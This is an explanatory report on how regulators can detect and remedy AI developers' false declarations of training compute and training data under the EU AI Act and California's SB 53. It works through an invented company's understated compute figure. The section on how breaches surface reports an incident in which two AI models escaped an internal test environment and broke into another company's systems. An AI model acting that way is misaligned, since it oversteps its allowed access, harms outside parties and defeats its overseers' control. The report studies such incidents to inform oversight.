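# Remedies when AI developers' breaches of compute, data or deployment rules are discovered after release

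## The rules, the kinds of release and how breaches come to light

In the European Union, California and elsewhere, the law requires companies that train the largest AI models to disclose how they made a model and to manage the risks it may pose. A developer can break one of these rules without anyone outside the company noticing until the model is in use. By then, customers rely on it and other firms have built products on it. A regulator or court that learns of the breach may be able to fine the developer, order it to correct the model or its paperwork, suspend access, take the model off the market, recall copies, or order the developer to destroy the model. Which remedy makes sense depends first on which rule the developer broke.

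### Training compute and why laws count it

An AI model of the kind at issue is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs, and whoever holds the finished weights can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP is easily confused with operations per second, which measure how fast a chip works. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues liken the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed.

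A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 contained the first one. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but by then the EU had written a threshold into law. Pistillo and colleagues give six reasons why compute thresholds are appealing. Training compute tends to rise with a model's performance, and every developer needs it. It is objective, the developer can estimate it before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. And because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts small companies and university researchers. When a regulator suspects a breach, the most important of these claims is that others can verify the figure afterwards.

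They also concede that compute is a rough proxy. It does not track every risk, and better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so they would treat a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A developer that trains above a threshold takes on duties under these rules, but it does nothing unlawful just by crossing the threshold, and its model is not necessarily dangerous. The breach to be remedied is concealing the compute figure or failing to carry out those duties.

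### Rules on compute, data and deployment

The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* puts the threshold for this category at 10^23 FLOP, excluding specialised tools such as weather forecasters. Heavier duties apply to models with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a guide to the Act. The developer must then notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets that condition or after it becomes known that it will. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, meaning roughly that its failures could spread through the many products that depend on it. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce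 the risks, record and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against cyberattack.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year.

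Both figures appear to have still been in force in early December 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the European threshold, which dated from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi also reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the provisions on general-purpose models continued to apply as planned. In California, Governor Newsom announced on 1 December that he would issue an executive order to prepare state agencies for stricter rules. According to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026), those rules existed only as draft bills, and a new Legislature was to take office on 7 December.

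The AI Act requires developers of nearly all general-purpose models to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content used for training. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the Act's other documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, but it must still do both. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data online. Meeting these duties does not establish that the developer had a right to use the data. That depends on copyright and privacy law, so a developer may publish an accurate summary of content it copied unlawfully.

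One example of a deployment rule is the central duty in SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, reduces that possibility, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from theft. The statute counts as a catastrophe death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must not make materially false statements about whether it follows its framework, although the statute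 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

This rule is odd in that the company writes the standard by which the state will later judge it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies hold most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. According to the report, California must still make several design choices in putting the law into effect, including how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail matters a good deal for enforcement because it is hard to show that a developer broke a vague promise.

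### Hosted and open-weight release

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This definition covers both hosted and open-weight releases. In a hosted release, users send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and never hold the weights. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Models above the EU threshold exist in both forms. For example, *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, whose weights Meta published.

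Hosted and open-weight releases differ in how much control the developer keeps. The developer of a hosted model can add a filter, close an account or switch the whole service off. It can do none of this to copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, and a skilled user can strip out the safeguards that came with them. European law takes some account of this. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists the release strategy and the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that may influence systemic risk. Developers can also limit who uses a hosted model. Anthropic said that it would restrict Claude Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find flaws in software, to selected and vetted partners. If a regulator later found a breach in such a release, it would have a short list of users to deal with.

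Either arrangement may involve downstream developers, firms or people who build a product or a modified model on someone else's model. They have usually broken no rule themselves, but a measure against the original model can disable what they sell.

### Finished and continuing breaches

Some breaches are already over by the time anyone discovers them. If a developer copied protected works without permission in order to train on them, the copying happened during development, and later good conduct cannot undo it. Likewise, a developer that misses the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission cannot undo the breach by notifying it later.

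Other breaches last for as long as the developer offers the model. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to monitor a model for misuse but never does. It breaks the rule every day that the model is in service, and it can end the breach by starting to monitor. An order to comply suits this kind of breach well but can do little about unlawful copying that took place two years ago. Many actual cases will involve both finished and continuing breaches, because one false figure at the start can leave a series of later duties undone. A harder question, on which lawyers can reasonably differ, is whether a model trained on unlawfully obtained data is itself a continuing wrong or only the product of a finished one.

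### How breaches surface

The people most likely to know that a compute figure or a data summary is false work for the developer. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. A panel of experts Newsom convened seems to have seen a gap too, since its November 2026 recommendations include extending protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

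In Europe the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream developers. The Future of Life Institute points out that downstream developers could be useful informants because they hold technical documentation from the original developer and know the model better than most people do. It was previously unclear whether the AI Act's general right of complaint covered models or only finished AI systems. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), any person or organisation, including watchdog groups, can now use the complaint tool to report a suspected infringement within the AI Office's exclusive remit. A scientific panel can also vote by simple majority to send the Office a formal alert about a risky model, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

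Regulators can also ask developers for information. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. This is sensible, but if the Office sorts developers by what they have declared, a developer that has understated its compute will not receive the extra questions.

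Incidents attract the most attention, but so far they have been an unreliable source of information for authorities. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the episode fell outside California's disclosure rules and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce it. It fell outside the rules partly because SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Newsom's panel has recommended wider incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days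 to 48 hours. Even so, an incident shows what a model can do but reveals little about how many operations or whose data went into training it.

Litigation may reveal more, since a court can compel a company to hand over internal records. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint alleges that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

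### An invented case: Veltmar

The remedies are easier to compare on one set of facts, so this report uses an invented case. Veltmar, a company with an annual turnover of EUR 20 billion, sells a general-purpose model in the EU. It first released the model after August 2025, so the extra time that the AI Act allows for older models does not apply. Veltmar declared a training compute of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was about 1.6 × 10^25. The AI Office discovers the discrepancy when the model has been on sale for six months.

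The declared figure is half the real one, which puts the model at 80 per cent of the EU threshold instead of 160 per cent. On the declared figure, Veltmar had only the basic duties, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content, but in fact it also had to notify the Commission within two weeks. Training passed 10^25 FLOP with three-eighths of the computation still to come, so the two weeks began, at the latest, while the model was still in training. California's SB 53 does not require Veltmar to publish a safety framework, however large its revenue, because 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP is less than a sixth of the state's 10^26 threshold.

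Veltmar's breach is therefore mixed. The false declaration and the missed notice are finished acts, but its failure to carry out the evaluations, risk assessment and security work required for a model with systemic risk continues for as long as it sells the model. It is still unclear whether the understatement was a mistake or a deception, and whether Veltmar kept the model on its own servers or also published the weights. Nobody can yet say whether the model is dangerous, because Veltmar has not done the evaluations that might have shown this.

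## Checking a declaration of training compute

A regulator that doubts a declaration has to find out whether the developer reported the right figure for the training it disclosed, and whether it did any training it didn't disclose. Veltmar's figure of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be wrong for the run the AI Office knows about, or it could be right for that run but leave out half of the training, done on machines Veltmar never mentioned. The declared figure is easier to test, because paperwork about the declared run can expose a wrong number but reveals little about training that happened elsewhere.

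### Two ways to estimate training compute

There are two standard ways to calculate training compute. One starts from the model's design and the other from the chips that trained it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), an outside study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains both.

The parameter-based estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are short pieces of text. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations for every parameter (for present purposes, the same thing as a weight), and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. This gives the formula

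training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" is there because some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only part of themselves for each token. Suppose that Veltmar's model has 200 billion parameters, all of them active, and that Veltmar trained it on 13 trillion tokens. The estimate is then

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based estimate ignores the model and looks at the machines:

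training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training actually achieves. It usually falls between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for other calculations to finish. Suppose that Veltmar used 10,000 chips for 46 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and that each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, close to the figure that Erben and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100. Forty-six days is 3,974,400 seconds, so

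10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 3,974,400 × 0.40 ≈ 1.57 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results agree to within one per cent. A regulator should expect a larger gap with real figures, though it can still be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives only about 6 per cent more compute than the simple parameter formula.

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate but rely mainly on the hardware-based one. It works for any training technique, and companies regard the number of chips they used as less sensitive than the model's design or the size of its dataset. However, it lumps together everything the chips did. If the law counts only some kinds of computation, only the parameter-based method can separate them.

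### What a comparison of estimates can prove

The study would treat a more than tenfold difference between the two estimates as implausible, and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. It cites earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues, who found that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two without any dishonesty when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

Veltmar used about twice as much training compute as it declared. If the AI Office estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from press reports and guesses about utilisation, Veltmar could reasonably reply that its own figure was within the normal range of disagreement between estimates. Comparing estimates alone therefore cannot prove that a developer declared only half the compute it used.

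The AI Office can, however, demand documents from the developer instead of guessing. The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, even one below the threshold, to document the computation used, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers include an annex on training compute. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the guidelines accept either method as long as the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* adds that developers must keep records of how they made the estimate.

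Veltmar's declaration is about 49 per cent too low, so it fails that standard once the AI Office has the true inputs. The margin also means that an honest developer could estimate its compute as accurately as the guidelines require and still exceed the threshold without knowing it. For example, if its estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is 30 per cent too low, the true figure is a little above 10^25.

The larger difficulty is that the developer also supplies the inputs. Veltmar could claim that it trained on 6.5 trillion tokens and achieved only 20 per cent utilisation. The parameter formula would then give 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware formula 7.9 × 10^24. These false estimates would match each other and the declaration, and the claimed utilisation would still be within the usual range. Erben and colleagues concede that a regulator cannot detect fraudulent reporting with this kind of comparison.

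Comparing the hardware and parameter estimates is better at catching mistakes. Chips typically work twice as fast when the number format is half the size, so an engineer who looked up the peak speed for 32-bit numbers when the training had used 16-bit numbers would halve the hardware estimate. The parameter estimate would stay at 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP. A twofold gap proves nothing by itself, but it would give the AI Office a reason to ask for the calculation, where the mistake would be easy to see.

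### Disputes about what counts

A developer can also get the total wrong because it misunderstands which computation the law counts. The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, and a recital to the AI Act (an explanatory passage in its preamble) refers to activities and methods intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower working rule that counts computation contributing directly to updates of the released model's parameters and leaves out abandoned experiments.

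Developers often train a model on synthetic data, such as text that another model has written, and readings can differ widely on whether the computation used to generate it counts. Erben and colleagues would not count this computation, because the same text can train many models and an auditor can hardly tell how much computation it took, since one developer might generate ten answers to a question and keep the best while another might generate a hundred. But the recital lists synthetic data generation among the methods that enhance a model, as the study acknowledges, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines count it, along with pre-training and fine-tuning.

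Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, raises a similar problem. Under the study's rule, if the larger model stays fixed, only the compute it uses to produce examples would count. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the guidelines also take into account the compute used to make the larger model. A developer that followed the study's rule instead of the guidelines could honestly declare a much smaller number.

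Post-training, the further training that teaches a finished model to follow instructions or reason through problems, used to take too little compute to matter much. Erben and colleagues calculate that one post-training step for Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the original model. But they also cite an estimate that DeepSeek devoted about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model to post-training. A developer that still left this stage out of its count from habit could fail to notice that it had crossed the threshold.

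Veltmar could not use most of these disputes to explain its figure. The 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP covers only training the final model on 13 trillion tokens. Any compute used to generate synthetic data or run a larger model would add to that total. Veltmar's best innocent explanation is that it trained the model in two stages of similar size and its staff believed only the first counted.

The company's planning documents would help to test this. The parameter formula can be applied before training starts, and booking 10,000 chips for 46 days requires planning. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will exceed the threshold. If Veltmar's internal forecast was 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office would want to know who changed the figure and why. The answer also matters for the remedy, since a regulator may want to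 treat an honest misreading differently from a lie.

### Evidence from outside the company

To check a developer's declaration of training compute, a regulator needs evidence from someone else or records that the developer could not easily have altered. Six kinds of evidence recur in the literature, and they differ in whether a regulator can still obtain them once a model is on sale.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | Does it work after release? | Does it exist yet? |
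|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | The cloud company | Yes, if the company has kept them | The data exist, but the legal power to obtain them is unclear |
| Energy use | The developer or the data centre | Yes, if the readings are detailed enough | The data partly exist |
| Benchmark scores | Nobody, if the regulator can use the model | Yes | Yes, as a rough screen |
| Partial re-running of training | The developer, and the operator of a secure data centre | Only if the developer saved the right records during training | Research stage |
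| Accounting for all chip-hours | The data centre | Only with records from the training period | Research stage |
| Chip-level logs | Chip makers and the developer | Only if the chips had the feature during training | Limited versions |

Cloud companies' records are the most obvious place to start. Many developers rent chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which record how many chips each customer used and for how long for billing. According to Erben and colleagues, a customer that used tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for a certain length of time has probably carried out a large training run. The regulator can then estimate the compute by multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the time and an assumed utilisation.

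Veltmar's bill would show about 11 million chip-hours. At 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, that is between 7.9 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the declared figure is just within the bottom of this range. Even a complete and accurate bill would therefore not prove the breach. But Veltmar would have to claim that it ran an expensive cluster about as inefficiently as anyone does, and the AI Office could reasonably ask to see the utilisation logs. If the logs showed 40 per cent utilisation, the declared figure would be too low.

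The legal problems are harder than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues say that it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to cloud companies' data, and that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. An honest developer under suspicion would have good reason to agree. The records are weaker evidence if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and a determined developer might divide its work among several cloud companies so that no one company's records showed all of it.

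The regulator can also estimate chip-hours from the energy used in training and compare the result with the developer's figures. If each of Veltmar's chips, together with its share of the cooling and networking equipment, drew one kilowatt, the training would have consumed about 11 gigawatt-hours. The regulator needs readings that separate the training from everything else in the building, and it would have to verify any energy figure that Veltmar supplied. Readings from the electricity supplier would be more independent, although they would normally cover the whole site. As with the cloud bill, the regulator would still have to establish how efficiently the chips were working.

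A regulator can use benchmark scores to check declared compute without the developer's help. Researchers have found that language models get better at predicting unseen text in a fairly regular way as training compute rises, which lets them forecast how models will do on standard tests. Erben and colleagues propose working in the other direction, from test scores to compute. If a model does much better on a range of tests than others with the same declared compute, the regulator should investigate. This works particularly well after release, when anyone can test the model.

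Estimating training compute from test scores is too imprecise to settle Veltmar's case. Compute predicts average results over many tasks better than results on any one task, and better data or a better training method can make a model look as though it used more compute than it did. A developer can also train a model to do badly on known tests. Better engineering could easily explain a twofold difference between declared and estimated compute, so an unusually high score should lead to a request for documents, not a finding that the developer broke the law.

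### Records made during training

The other three kinds of evidence depend on preparations made before or during training. Much of the research on them concerns treaties between states, in which the suspected cheat may be a government with considerable resources. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for such treaties. Four of them would prohibit training above a set threshold, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the two strictest, Veltmar's training would itself have been a violation, whereas under the AI Act it only triggered further duties. A company is a weaker adversary than a government, and the AI Office can demand documents from it, so some of these kinds of evidence may become useful for domestic regulation before they are good enough for a treaty.

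#### Re-running part of the training

A regulator could repeat a small sample of Veltmar's training, since repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the basic procedure. During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights and records which data came next. Later, a verifier loads one of the copies, trains it on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. Repeating one per cent of Veltmar's training would take about 110,000 chip-hours, or a little under five days on 1,000 chips.

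The sample has to come from a complete chain of records that starts before training and ends with the released weights. If Veltmar handed over records for only 6.5 trillion tokens, the last saved copy would not match the model it sells, while records for all 13 trillion would contradict its declaration. The verifier could then put the token count from the complete records into the parameter formula.

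Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a developer might be able to fabricate records of training that never happened, so verifiers would need further tests to catch this. Results are also likely to match only approximately. The practical obstacle is finding a secure place to do the work, because the developer has to hand over its weights and data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". They are writing about rival states, and a European company may find it easier to trust its own regulator, but the weights of a leading model would be a tempting target for theft anywhere.

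Signed records would make it harder for a developer to change its account of training after an investigation begins. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes attaching signed statements to the exact file that contains the model. They would cover the data and code, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a checksum of the training logs, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the logs. The chip type and duration supply two of the inputs for the hardware formula, but a regulator would still need to know the number of chips and their utilisation. A signature shows that nobody has altered a record since it was signed, but not that the record was accurate in the first place.

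A working prototype called *AIBoMGen* (2026) avoids part of this problem by running the training job itself and generating the record. So far it handles only classification and regression on tables and images, which are far simpler tasks than training a language model with 200 billion parameters. Such records could also help show which data a developer used.

#### Accounting for all chip-hours

In compute accounting, a data centre explains everything its chips did over a period. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the data centre keeps a register of its activities, lets a verifier check the entries, and then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. The verifier might check the entries by re-running a few of the recorded computations.

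Suppose Veltmar's cluster had been under such a regime. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 23 days and 5.6 million chip-hours. The cluster was busy for 11 million chip-hours, so Veltmar would have to account for the other 5.4 million. It could claim that the declared run was very slow and took up those hours too. Baker and colleagues list unnecessarily slow workloads among the signs of hidden computing, along with chips that draw more power than the declared work should need. But to identify a slow workload, the verifier has to know how fast it should have run, and Baker and colleagues count estimating this among the unsolved research problems.

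A verifier could also record the data that enters and leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect this data as raw evidence of how the operator used its chips. Others would still have to judge whether that use was lawful, and the method does not help find clusters that the operator has hidden.

Accounting of this kind would show whether a known data centre was doing something other than what its operator declared, which the estimation formulas cannot do. But it has to be in place during the training. After release, the AI Office could try to reconstruct the register from job schedules and bills, with much less assurance that those records were complete.

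#### Logs from the chips themselves

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, and a limited version of this already exists. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor that monitors all data entering and leaving an AI chip. Both would sit in a sealed enclosure that erases the secret signing keys if someone tries to open it. The added processors in a cluster could combine their counts to certify that a developer trained a model with less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model's design.

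This would suit the AI Act unusually well, because the regulator needs to know whether a model is above or below 10^25 FLOP and the developer would like to keep other details of the training private. With such devices in place, Veltmar could not have obtained a certificate for its claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the architecture would also guard against counting the same operations twice.

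The devices are not ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was feasible but acknowledged that several technical problems remained and that early versions might have to compromise on security. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about relying on features built into the chips. They report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technology in 2024, and they estimate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion. The log has to be made during training, so this approach can only help with models trained on suitably equipped chips.

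### Power meters

A cheaper option is to put a meter on the data centre's power supply, where the operator cannot interfere with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) developed a method for detecting training from power use. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Each cycle lasts about a second. A data centre that is only answering users' requests does not show this regular cycle.

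A training run's power use fluctuates at a frequency that drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a detector tuned to one frequency fails. Kimpson and colleagues used Viterbi tracking, a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then finds the highest-scoring path through the frames. A path gains points for following a fluctuation that stands out from the background and loses points for each jump in frequency. The program raises an alarm if the path's average score exceeds a level that only one per cent of recordings without a large training run would reach.

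The tracker detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. One of the simpler detectors tested for comparison fell from 98 to 59 per cent when the beat drifted slightly. The meter must take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second, which is not demanding.

They also tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one seriously weakened the tracker, and in its strongest form it hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the tracker still detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, training an equally good model under this disguise also used 93 to 267 per cent more compute. A developer trying to avoid the cost of complying with safety rules would gain little by doubling its computing bill, though one concealing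 a military project might accept the expense.

These detection rates come from simulated data. The simulation of training rests on published measurements, but the simulation of a data centre serving users was built for the study and has not been checked against real recordings. Other regular loads can also set off the tracker, including some ordinary uses of a finished AI model.

A follow-up, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), used real measurements, but of the current drawn by GPUs (the usual kind of AI chip) rather than by a whole site. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and trained a detector to recognise permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded intervals that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with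 declared work, typically within three seconds.

The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if it were typical, a monitor would raise about 125 false alarms over the 46 days of Veltmar's training, each needing investigation. The detector also depends on a reference recording that the verifier makes while no training is running. If the operator is already training at that point, the monitor can miss hidden training later and give no sign that anything is wrong.

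Meters would have helped the AI Office less than these results might suggest, because they detect whether training is happening, and Veltmar never denied that it had trained a model. It lied or erred about the amount of compute, which the beat does not measure. A meter installed in advance might have shown that training lasted 46 days when Veltmar's account implied 23, but a meter installed after release can only record later activity. Its main use would be to detect secret training of another model at a data centre whose operator says it is serving users.

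### Finding training that nobody declared

If Veltmar did half its training on machines that the AI Office has never heard of, the Office has to find them. Erben and colleagues suggest that governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. They also suggest that regulators could keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using company announcements and disclosures by chip sellers, with satellite images and similar surveillance as a last resort.

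President Biden's executive order, since revoked, took something like both approaches. It required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training highly capable models, and companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. Veltmar's 10,000 chips have a combined peak of about 10^19, a tenth of that. A cluster can therefore be large enough to train a model past the EU threshold in about a month but too small to meet the American threshold for reporting clusters.

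Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a regulator that looks only for large buildings may miss a run spread over many smaller ones. Few companies make advanced AI chips, which makes the supply chain easier to watch. But tracking takes international cooperation and a lot of time, and regulators would have to locate chips sold before it began separately.

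Baker and colleagues argue that no single method needs to be perfect if several independent ones can catch the same violation. They propose six layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. They think it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research advances substantially, but that the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

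When a breach is discovered after release, the AI Office therefore has to rely heavily on people and ordinary business records. EU law already protects employees who report infringements of the AI Act, and the Office's whistleblower tool is open. Baker and colleagues caution that such programmes depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A hidden run on thousands of chips would involve at least the engineers who trained the model and the company that supplied the machines. If one of them provided an invoice for a second cluster, the AI Office could put the extra chip-hours into the same hardware formula and ask Veltmar to explain the result.

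## Checking a declaration of training data

A declaration about training data is harder to check than one about training compute, which is a single number that a regulator can check against chips, time and electricity. A data declaration covers millions of separate documents, and the disputed part is often a denial. Suppose a newspaper publisher suspects Veltmar of training on its archive of 100,000 articles, and Veltmar says it did not. To confirm the denial, the AI Office would have to account for all 13 trillion tokens of training data, because the articles could be anywhere among them. It cannot find the answer by inspecting the finished model, because the weights do not list the training texts.

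It is also sometimes unclear what counts as using a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, and that a paraphrase may preserve a text's sensitive content without matching its wording. If Veltmar collected blogs that quoted the newspaper at length, its model could have learned much of an article that Veltmar never downloaded.

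### The public summary

Veltmar has to publish its summary of training content on an official form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The developer identifies itself and the model, gives the types of content and the overall size of the training data, and describes its sources. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the summary must cover every stage of training.

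For websites, the developer lists the top 10 per cent of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. According to Pinsent Masons, small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For private datasets obtained from third parties, other than those licensed commercially by rightsholders, a general description is enough unless their use is already public, in which case the developer needs to name them. Bertuzzi noted in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (2025) that it was unclear whether the 10 per cent applied to each type of content or to all of it together.

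The newspaper's domain could therefore be missing from Veltmar's summary either because Veltmar never scraped it or because it fell in the other 90 per cent. If the domain appeared, the publisher would learn that Veltmar took something from the site, but not which articles. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* predicts that the large developers will publish nearly identical lists, since they all train on almost everything publicly available.

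Compliance has been poor even with these modest demands. By the time the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 models lacked one. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gave most of the 38 summaries it assessed a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content itself but can act on complaints and on alerts from the scientific panel. The first evidence that a summary is false therefore usually has to come from outside the company.

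### Extracting memorised text

The most persuasive evidence an outsider can find is the model reproducing text it was trained on. If a short prompt makes the model produce several sentences of a newspaper article word for word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, list the usual conditions for such a test. The output should be long, for example 50 tokens, and hard to predict. The prompt should be short or random-looking, so that the tester has not supplied the answer. They regard this kind of extraction as sound proof because a model that had never seen the text would almost never produce it.

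A model's good summary of a work is much weaker evidence that the model was trained on it. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues reply that a model could have learned to do this from Wikipedia and other pages about the books.

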